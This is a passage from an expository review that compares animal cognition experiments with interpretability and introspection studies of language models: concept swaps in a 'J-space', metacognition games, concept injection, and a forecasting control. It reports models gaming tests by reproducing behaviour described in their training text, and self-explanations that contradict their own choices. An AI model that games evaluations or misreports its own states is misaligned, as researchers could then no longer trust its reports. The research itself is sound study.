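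Such instructions also left much of the model's internal state unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed, barely responded. Sentences in the past tense produced the opposite pattern, shifting a similar probe for tense by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A model can therefore encode the tense of a sentence without being disposed to name it, and a researcher using only the lens would have missed this.

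### Swapping a step the model never writes

A word in the lens shows only that the activations carry the concept. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

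They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the most probable 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Greenblatt's tests of two-step questions did not include this kind of intervention.

The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly rather than through the animal. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself. If both worked by changing the answer directly, they should have worked at the same layers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, so the model apparently used the animal before computing the number.

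The J-space also affected the model's answers more than its size would suggest. The researchers made a probe for each unspoken concept from prompts that implied it in different ways, then split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space part at its original value, the success rate fell to 6%, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

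A concept can influence the text before the model writes the word for it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", to suit the rhyme the model was about to write.

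If the model has one shared representation of France, a single swap should change every answer that depends on it. The researchers made the same swap, "France" for "China", whether the prompt asked for the capital, the language or the continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Separate stored answers about France would not explain this, because the swap contained no information about which question the prompt asked.

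The swap did not work this reliably in general. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it worked on 76 of 192 attempts at normal strength and on 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked on 42 of 48 attempts with countries and on none of 48 with numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that differ from those for the number words.

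### Tasks that do not need the shared concept

In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that did not name its language. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
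| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after a French sentence has been inserted | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. The intervention showed that some answers depended on the "Spanish" representation and others did not. Reading the activations alone would not have revealed this, because "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks.

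The model could still have used the language of the passage to write the fluent continuation, because the swap affected only the question and left information about Spanish in the activations for the passage. The swap therefore changed only one of at least two ways the model could use the same fact.

A second experiment applied the swap at every position. When a passage has lines of roughly equal length, a model that continues it breaks its own lines at about the same place, so it must keep some count of characters. While the model did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and trying to swap any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked about the length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. It is unsurprising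 that the line break did not move, since there was hardly anything in the J-space to swap. But the experiment confirms that the model keeps a usable count in some other form and brings it into the J-space when a question requires it.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, over a range of layers. They spared the directions for words the model was about to say, so that they would not just be blocking its answers. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model could still classify sentiment, find an answer in a passage and choose between multiple-choice answers about as well as before. But it became worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating and writing sonnets. Removing the directions harmed school mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because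 the text then held the intermediate results.

Removing the J-space badly impaired the model's answers to open trivia questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, is therefore too broad when it lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, perhaps because it only had to recognize the correct answer in the prompt.

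The claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of automatic processing in a language model, which would make the claim true by definition. The claim is informative only if researchers can classify a task as automatic in advance, as they can with continuing a text, which the model practised throughout pretraining. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary task will involve the J-space.

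### Avoiding a word and waiting for one

The researchers also ran an exclusion test, which Dehaene and Naccache had suggested. They wrote sentences that hinted at something without naming it. One hinted at France by describing a holiday with croissants, a visit to the Louvre and a climb up a well-known iron tower. The researchers instructed the model to name either the implied country or a different one. They kept 63 items on which the model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 under the first instruction and at most 0.15 under the second. Subtracting the second probability from the first, as Jacoby did, gives a difference of at least 0.70, so the model already controlled its answers well on these items before any intervention.

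They then removed the direction for the implied concept. At late layers, this made the model less likely to produce the word under both instructions, as expected if these layers prepare the word for output. At earlier layers of the J-space's range, removing the direction had little effect on naming but made the model about five times as likely to produce the word when told to avoid it. Removing the direction for another concept of the same category, such as a different country, had a much smaller effect.

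The early state therefore seems to matter for avoiding "France" but not for saying it. General damage is an unlikely explanation, since it should have affected naming too. Naming may have survived because later layers could infer France again from the Louvre and the iron tower, which were still in the sentence. To avoid the word, the model may need to identify it earlier, while it can still choose an alternative. However, the fivefold increase in failures started from a low rate. A model that failed 3% of the time would then fail 15% of the time and still usually succeed.

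The language-model version of trace conditioning is less developed. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the J-space study, proposed sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, every sequence that starts with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Dehaene and Naccache report, without giving figures, that preliminary results suggest removing the J-space impairs prediction of the last word at longer gaps, but not when the two words are adjacent.

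This resembles the pattern reported in animals, but an animal cannot go back and hear a tone that has stopped, whereas a language model can use attention to retrieve what it computed at "violin", however many words have followed. If a model fails at long gaps, it may have kept a trace but had trouble picking out the right earlier word, because a longer gap adds words that compete for attention. Researchers could distinguish this from a failure to keep a trace by making the first word easier to identify without shortening the gap.

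### Words that appear after a mistake

Allen's second sign of a concept was that an animal detects some of its own errors. The J-space may offer a parallel. Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. In the base model, the figures were 17% and 30%. These words did not appear in either model when it was told to think about the concept.

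These words could equally be a reaction to the lapse or to the instruction. Suppression almost never worked, so researchers cannot separate the two from this experiment. They would need trials on which the model did keep the concept out of the J-space, to see whether "damn" appeared on those too. Allen also required the animal to learn from its mistakes, which this experiment did not test in the model.

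Another result shows a conflict that the model did not express. The researchers asked the model to choose between two options, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, and then supplied the beginning of an answer that chose the option it had rejected. "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. "BUT" was much weaker in the base model, and also when the supplied answer matched the model's preference.

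### A partial replication

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Dehaene and Naccache, and another is by Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of language models. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so Nanda and two colleagues tried several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public.

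Tests of concepts shared between languages worked. Swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak effect in the right direction, and instructing the model to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The tests of planned rhymes and of arithmetic failed. Nanda suggests that Qwen may be less capable than Claude or that the researchers may have made mistakes, so these failures are weak evidence about whether the results apply to language models generally.

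On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that some questions did not require two steps. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may both contain a component for being French. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then combine "French" with "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying France.

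This explanation fits Claude less well. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, and was also more effective in the layers between the two steps. Nanda finds the overall evidence for a store of intermediate results compelling, but is less sure of the details.

### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. When answering a question required the concept of photosynthesis, the lens showed at best "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried another way to find directions for longer words. They averaged the activations at the end of passages that led up to a word, then subtracted what was common to all words. With these directions they could swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" and change the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens,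 this method sometimes shows the final answer too early.

The effect of vocabulary was visible in Qwen, which has many Chinese tokens that each express a whole phrase. On ambiguous sentences such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," Nanda and colleagues found tokens meaning "what does it mean". When they pushed the activations away from the directions for these tokens, the model recognized puns and other wordplay less often. The finding is preliminary, and steering can simply disrupt a model. But if it holds, similar states in other models may go undetected only because an English vocabulary has no single token for them.

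A list of words also does not show how the concepts fit together. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could all appear in the lens without showing who bit whom, so the presence of several words does not establish that the model has combined them into a thought. A missing word is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### One workspace or many separate states

The study's title refers to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed into a theory of the brain. According to this theory, many specialized processes work in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all of these processes.

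The third commentary is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI. Butlin and colleagues divide the claim that a model has such a workspace into three claims of increasing strength:

- Some of its representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
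- The stream also connects specialized modules in the way that global workspace theory describes.

They find strong support for the first claim but are not fully convinced of the second. The states in the J-space might have little in common apart from tending to produce words. Gurnee and colleagues found that later parts of the network amplify J-space directions unusually strongly, and take this as a sign that the model makes this information widely available. But the lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so the selected directions might have that influence for many unrelated reasons. On the third claim, the study did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate modules.

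The measurements of capacity have a similar weakness. About 25 directions are active at a time, but several may belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two at a single layer. After a few animal names, the lens showed nearly all the animals on an 80-word list, including those the model had not yet read. The model had apparently represented the category, which the lens displayed as many separate words. Since the lens also misses concepts without a token, none of these figures is a direct count of the concepts the model represents.

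Dehaene and Naccache are more willing to call the J-space a workspace, and they hold that being conscious of something is just having it in such a workspace. Butlin and colleagues treat availability and subjective experience as separate concepts, and are highly uncertain whether language models have any experience. The swapping experiments support the claim that the model uses these states, but they are not evidence for either side of this dispute.

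Both theory and brain recordings also suggest testing whether entry into the J-space is all-or-none. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to produce either a strong, widespread brain response or a weak, brief one, with little in between. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown this pattern for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the starting vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the mixture. From about a third of the way through the model, they settled close to one country or the other, even when the mixture was evenly balanced.

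This is part of what the theory predicts, but activations outside the J-space also settled on one country, though somewhat later and less sharply. A sudden choice between two interpretations also differs slightly from a sudden change from absent to present. To test for the second, Dehaene and Naccache had proposed showing the same picture at many levels of contrast to a model that accepts images. Activations outside the J-space in early layers should rise gradually with the contrast, while the matching word in the J-space should stay absent up to some level and then appear abruptly.

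## Opting out, betting and reporting on internal states

An internal state can carry information about the subject as well as the world. Someone who has forgotten a phone number usually notices before dialling, and looks it up. Psychologists use the term metacognition for this monitoring and control of one's own mental processes. Animals can't report forgetting something, but they can decline a memory test, and researchers can check whether they decline the tests they would have failed.

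### Monkeys that could decline a test

Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2001. A rhesus monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen. After a delay long enough for it to forget some of the pictures, the monkey could either take a memory test or decline it. In the test, it had to touch the same picture among others. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining always earned a less attractive food. On some trials, the monkey had to take the test.

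Accuracy on these forced trials is the baseline for accuracy on the tests a monkey chooses to take. For example, if a monkey remembered half of the pictures and guessed among four on the rest, it would get 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of the forced tests right. It would score the same on chosen tests if it declined at random, but would get them all right if it declined whenever it had forgotten. Hampton's monkeys did better on chosen tests than on forced ones. *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) reproduces one monkey's results, in which this advantage was largest at the long delays, where forgetting is most common.

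Hampton also directly controlled whether the monkeys had anything to remember by showing no picture before the delay on some trials. The monkeys had not seen such trials before, and they declined the test on the great majority of them.

### Other reasons to decline

An animal could also decline difficult tests without any information about its own memory. In the first study of this kind, in 1995, a dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one, and the dolphin used it mostly for tones just below 2,100 Hz. But the dolphin had often received no reward after those tones, so it may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it heard them.

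Hampton calls such cues public, because an observer could use them too. For example, a psychologist can judge whether they could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, and a friend can judge this about as well. The friend is much worse at judging whether the psychologist remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, because that judgment depends on a private cue.

Reward history is a poor explanation of the monkeys' choices, since they saw new pictures every day. They could have used the length of the delay as a public cue, but this would not explain why they did better on chosen than on forced tests after the same delay. The missing picture was also a public cue, but the monkeys had had no chance to learn how it affected their rewards.

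Animals may also be responding to their own hesitation. A monkey that does not know the answer may look back and forth between the pictures, and could learn to decline whenever it does so. Or the responses may compete, so that a monkey is more likely to press the button for declining when it has no strong urge to touch one of the pictures. Both explanations are unlikely for Hampton's monkeys, which had to choose whether to take the test before the test pictures appeared. According to Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2025), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, most studies lack this control because they offer the choice and the test at the same time.

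Betting avoids competition differently, by asking for the judgment after the answer. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which monkeys saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether they were right, they chose between two icons. The risky icon gave a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for an error, while the other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

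This comes close to Allen's requirement that an animal with a concept detect some of its own mistakes. The monkeys also bet sensibly when they moved from perceptual tests to memory tests, so they had not merely learned which pictures were difficult. However, they answered more slowly when they were wrong, and they could have bet small because they had answered slowly. In that case, they would have detected their errors from their response times, which an observer could also measure.

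### A fading trace that is enough

Allison Foote and Crystal adapted Hampton's design for rats. The rats had to classify a noise as short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds) by pressing one of two levers. A correct press earned six food pellets, a wrong press earned none, and declining the test earned three. The rats declined most often when the duration was close to the boundary between short and long, and they were less accurate on these difficult noises when they had to take the test than when they chose to. A rat that guesses between the two levers also earns three pellets on average, so declining made the reward certain but no larger on average than guessing would.

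Crystal has since argued that neither the rats' results nor the monkeys' require metacognition. The argument rests on a model that Smith and colleagues published in 2008. For Hampton's task, a simplified version gives the memory of the picture a strength that fades with time:

s(t) = e^(−kt) + noise

Here t is the delay, k is the rate of forgetting, and the noise is chance variation between trials. Declining has a constant strength, d, because it has always earned some food. The stronger tendency wins, so the monkey declines whenever s(t) is below d. Weak memories also cause most of the errors, so accuracy is higher on the tests the monkey chooses to take. If no picture has appeared, there is no memory to outweigh d, and the monkey declines. Crystal reports that the model reproduces Hampton's results, including the trials without a picture, and that another model based on ordinary associative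 learning does too.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the monkeys reflect on their memories, but a weaker one to the claim that they use information about them, because in the model, too, the choice depends on an internal quantity that varies with how well the monkey remembers. The dispute is whether the monkey also has a second state that represents the strength of the first. Hampton's least demanding proposal is a "memory flag", which indicates that a memory is present without giving its content. Such a flag may be hard to distinguish from the model in practice.

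Two results favour a separate judgment. *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) cites an experiment in which a second task interfered more with monkeys' judgments of their own performance than with their performance. If a single strength controlled both, we would expect them to decline together. In another experiment, monkeys were more confident about high-contrast images than low-contrast ones, although contrast made no difference to their accuracy. The state behind their confidence can therefore be wrong, which is one of the conditions for a representation. But the result also shows that their confidence depends partly on contrast, which is a public cue.

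Capuchin monkeys do much worse than rhesus monkeys on these tests, and the evidence for pigeons and dogs is weak. Hampton warns that such differences may come from how much each species has been studied, or from tests that suit some species better than others.

### Answering or delegating

A language model can describe its confidence, but it may only be imitating how people describe theirs. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore gave models a reason to act on their confidence without describing it. In the Delegate Game, a model and a teammate try to get as many questions right as they can together. The prompt first presents 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right. The model can then answer each new question or leave it to the teammate. Ackerman had already recorded the model's answers to the same questions without a teammate, and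 these answers serve as the forced trials.

Ackerman tested 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, on difficult science questions and obscure facts. A model that uses information about its own knowledge should mostly keep the questions it got right before, but a model could also do fairly well by delegating whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore calculated the partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to keep or delegate, controlling for visible features of the question. These features included its topic, its length and the proportion of non-letter characters. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

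Many models still showed a reliable correlation, but the highest was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and few models showed one on all four sets of questions. Correctness is a coarse measure, however, because a model can be confident and wrong. Where token probabilities were available for multiple-choice questions, Ackerman used their entropy instead:

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. The correlation between low entropy and the decision to answer reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

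Visible cues often affected the decision at least as much, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

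Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly, and OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering. In signal detection theory, this bias indicates a badly placed criterion and does not necessarily mean poor sensitivity.

Response competition is possible in language models too. If the model must produce either an answer or a token for delegating, a high score for one answer may reduce the probability of the delegation token. In another version of the test, Ackerman had models choose only between "answer" and "delegate", and asked for the answer afterwards. The correlation with entropy was weaker, but most of the models in this test still showed it.

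This version resembles Hampton's, except that the model sees the question before choosing, whereas the monkeys chose before seeing the test. Statistical controls can remove only the cues that Ackerman measured. A closer counterpart to the trials without a picture would be to train a model on a random half of a large set of invented facts, then let it delegate questions about all of them. If it delegated mainly the untrained questions, that would be much stronger evidence of a private cue, because trained and untrained questions would look alike.

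Ackerman's results also support the decision not to rely on models' self-descriptions. Models' direct confidence ratings mostly followed visible cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than their choices in the game did. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions unprompted. It put its score on the earlier questions at 22% in one explanation and 64% in another, and some explanations contradicted the choice it then made.

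### Avoiding one's own answer

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, resembles the exclusion task in which people must avoid a word they have read. A model gets a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. Ackerman tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to avoid the answer it would otherwise give.

Models sometimes change an answer just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore used a neutral version, which says that the earlier answer was lost in transmission, and calculated

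lift = (c(game) − c(neutral)) / (1 − c(neutral))

where c is the share of answers that change. A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game has a lift of 0.5, which is roughly the best that any model achieved.

Models could also change more answers by picking options at random, but those that changed more often than in the neutral version still beat chance on questions they had originally got wrong. Most of them also seemed to avoid implausible options, since they usually switched to the option that had been second most probable before. Some models' token probabilities became more spread out in the game, which could mean that they changed answers by adding noise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all these checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

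Even so, every model was more likely to change answers it had been less certain about. A model that could predict its answers should avoid the confident ones most easily. The instruction may instead lower the leading option's score by a limited amount, which changes the answer only when another option scores almost as high. This would still require the model to represent internally which option leads, but not to predict its own behaviour in any richer sense.

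### Raising and lowering confidence

Ackerman did not examine the models' activations, so the games don't show whether confidence causes the decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first measured models' confidence when the models had to answer, and later pushed the activations towards higher or lower confidence when the models could abstain. Models abstained less often when the researchers raised confidence and more often when they lowered it. In a statistical analysis, the change in confidence accounted for most of the effect, which makes it less likely that the intervention had simply made the models readier to answer.

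The researchers also varied the confidence threshold that the prompt told a model to meet before answering, and the models used their confidence to apply it. Confidence based on token probabilities influenced when the models abstained. The confidence they stated when asked separately also helped to predict abstention, although it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. As with the monkeys and the high-contrast images, the decision to answer depends partly on information that is a poorer guide to whether the answer is correct.

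### Reporting a concept that researchers put there

Verbal reports become more useful when researchers already know what a correct report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, arranged this by inserting concepts into the activations of Claude models. To obtain a vector for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a text that involved it and subtracted those on a comparable text that did not. For example, subtracting the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capitals gives a vector for "all caps". Lindsey then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer:

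h(new) = h + α · v

Here h is the original activations, v the concept's vector and α the injection strength. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. When Lindsey injected the vector for "all caps", Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, which gives a d′ of at least z(0.20) − z(0.03), or about 1. The models missed most injections, but their yes answers were informative, provided the injection did not itself make them more inclined to say yes.

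Lindsey counts a model's report of an internal state as introspection only if the report is correct and depends on that state through a connection inside the model, not through text the model has already written. A model that has mentioned bread five times, for example, could infer from the text that something is pushing it towards bread. In these experiments the model often reported an injection immediately, before its text could have revealed the concept.

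The model must also register the state as its own before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" merely because "love" is now the most probable word to end the sentence. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought makes this less likely, because the stimulation does not make the word "yes" more probable. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence that the model registers the state internally, and does not claim to have demonstrated that it does. The same problem affects the reports that changed when researchers swapped concepts in the J-space.

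### A word the model did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", at the start of the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. The model normally answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the exchange but injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional.

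The text was the same both times, so the answer must have depended on the earlier activations. The second answer was wrong, because the model had not produced the word. A state that normally helps to distinguish the model's own words from inserted ones led to a false report, and a representation should allow this kind of error. But the state might represent only that "bread" suited the context, not that the model had intended to say it.

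As in the later test with citrus fruits, Lindsey also had models write a set sentence while instructed either to think about something unrelated, such as aquariums, or not to think about it. Their activations matched the vector for aquariums more closely when they were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to, but in both cases the match was closer than usual. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. All the models did this, including those that were poor at detecting injections, so a model that can hold a concept in mind on request may not be able to report it.

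### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across layers, excluding incoherent replies.

| Model | Detected an injection (%) | Named the right concept (%) | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
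| Qwen3 235B | 3.6–53.9 | 1.3–13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7 | 0.7–12.9 | 0 of 50 |

The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. About 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but have no introspective access to what it is. They argue that when a model does name the right concept, it is because the injection keeps pushing its text towards that word.

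The timing of the guesses fits this explanation. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. At several earlier layers, including the one with the highest detection rate, stopping the injection made no clear difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Continued injection therefore cannot explain all the correct names, although an injection in the prompt could still influence the reply through attention.

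The researchers also tested whether an injection makes a model say yes to other questions. It did not for simple questions with obvious answers. But at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself. Even at a layer where it reported injections into itself more often, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Because the injection causes this bias, trials without an injection could not have revealed it. At some layers, the detection rate was higher than the rate of yes answers to any of these control questions, so the bias does not fully explain the detections there.

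The models apparently encoded some of the injections they denied, but lost much of the signal in the last layers. Lederman and Mahowald applied the models' final step to the activations at earlier layers to estimate what each layer would answer. When the written answer was "no", the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. The ratio then fell in the last layers. Injections lowered this ratio for ordinary questions, so a general push towards "yes" is an unlikely explanation.

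### Natural choices and artificial states

Opting out requires no words and, except when researchers intervene, leaves the subject in its ordinary state, but researchers don't know which internal cue the subject uses. Even in Hampton's experiment, the cue might have been a general state of attention that the picture triggered, not the memory itself. With injection, researchers know exactly what they changed. But it puts models in a state that doesn't occur in training or ordinary use, and Lindsey cautions that the results may not carry over to natural conditions. A mechanism that detects a large disturbance may not respond to the thoughts a model normally has.

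The inserted-word and confidence experiments avoid part of this problem because they don't require the model to describe an artificial state. Researchers start with something the model does without interference, such as disowning "bread" or declining a question, and intervene only to find out what that behaviour depends on. For detailed reports, a better test would be to ask a model about a concept that arose naturally during a task and researchers had identified by other means. They could then remove the concept and check whether the report changed, while asking the same question about concepts the task had not involved.

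## How language models differ from animals as test subjects

Psychologists designed most of these tests for animals, and they rely on facts about animals that are not true of language models. A rat in a maze has not read about latent learning, gets hungry, is one individual, and either enters the dead end at each junction or does not. A researcher who gives the same test to a language model cannot assume any of this and has to look for controls to compensate.

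### Tests described in the training text

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had come to believe that the company's language model LaMDA could feel, leaked conversations in which LaMDA wrote that it was afraid of being turned off. The philosophers Andrews and Birch explain why such statements are poor evidence in *To know if we've created sentient AI* (also carried by York University's news site YFile, 2023). A person's report of fear is evidence of fear, but LaMDA's training text contained many believable descriptions of feelings, and its training made it good at producing similar text.

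A system games a test when it uses text written by people to reproduce behaviour that people find convincing, without having the state that the behaviour normally indicates. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. The system does not have to intend to deceive anyone. Researchers look for several signs of pain in a crab, such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once it is severe enough. A crab does not know that researchers count these as signs, so if many of them occur together, pain is the best explanation. Collecting more signs is less helpful with a language model, because its training text may describe all of them.

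The essay is about sentience, the capacity to feel. The problem is narrower for representation, since a model can hardly imitate a frightened person well without encoding something about fear. It arises mainly when researchers test a model with a well-known experiment. Many textbooks report that the late-fed rats improved as soon as they found food, so a model playing a rat in a written maze could improve at the right moment just because it learned from text describing this result.

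Animals can also pick up the expected answer, but from the experimenter rather than from text. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell recounts how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found in 1907 that Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression to decide when to stop. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst could remove the cue by changing who asked the question. Researchers cannot remove a language model's training text as easily, because the model's abilities come from it.

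### Forecasting the result from the literature

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (November 2026), Schulz and Scheuber proposed a control for this problem. Their main example is a study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a twenty-item clinical anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored in the range for little or no anxiety. When it was first given a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident, it scored in the high range, and adding a relaxation text brought the score partly back down. Something like anxiety may have risen and fallen in the model, or GPT-4 may have given the answers that its training text makes likely after such stories.

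The control tests whether someone who knows the literature but has never encountered GPT-4 would have predicted the same scores. Schulz and Scheuber use other language models to make these predictions. They give the same texts to at least two models, none from the tested model's developer, and have each predict the scores once for a person and once for a language model, under several wordings of the question. They decide beforehand how close a prediction must be to count as correct, and they account for how much the scores vary when they repeat the experiment.

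If the forecasts are correct, the experiment cannot distinguish an anxious state from a continuation of text, because both would produce the same scores. The model may still have the state. If the forecasts are wrong and the difference persists across repeated runs, researchers have a reason to examine the model's internals, but they do not yet have evidence of the state.

Schulz and Scheuber tried the control on the anxiety study with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All three predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall. When the researchers reran the experiment on these models and GPT-4o, both effects appeared in all four. The models did not predict two results. In the original study, GPT-4's score dropped after it read a vacuum-cleaner manual, but this drop did not reappear in the new runs. The relaxation text also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score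 by more than any model had predicted.

A forecasting model can read a prompt but not the changes that training makes to another model's weights. When the experience being tested came through training, Schulz and Scheuber propose using a "told copy", the model as it was before training, with the training examples or a description of them in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading about the experience was enough to produce the effect. If it does not, and the copy is able to use such descriptions, training did something that the description could not.

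An experiment with people suggests why this comparison is useful. Olsson and Phelps taught three groups to fear a face. One group received a shock after seeing it, another watched someone else receive the shock, and the third was only told that a shock would come. All three groups reacted in the same way to a face they could see. When the face appeared too briefly to notice, the group that had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

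Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies, most of which described a machine in psychiatric terms. None of the studies of models trained on text ruled out this explanation with a test. Language models coded the studies for the audit, and no person has checked the coding.

The control is strict and may discard true results. A model that did share a process with people would probably behave as the literature describes, and its results would then not count. Schulz and Scheuber accept this risk to avoid false claims, but they have not measured how often it happens.

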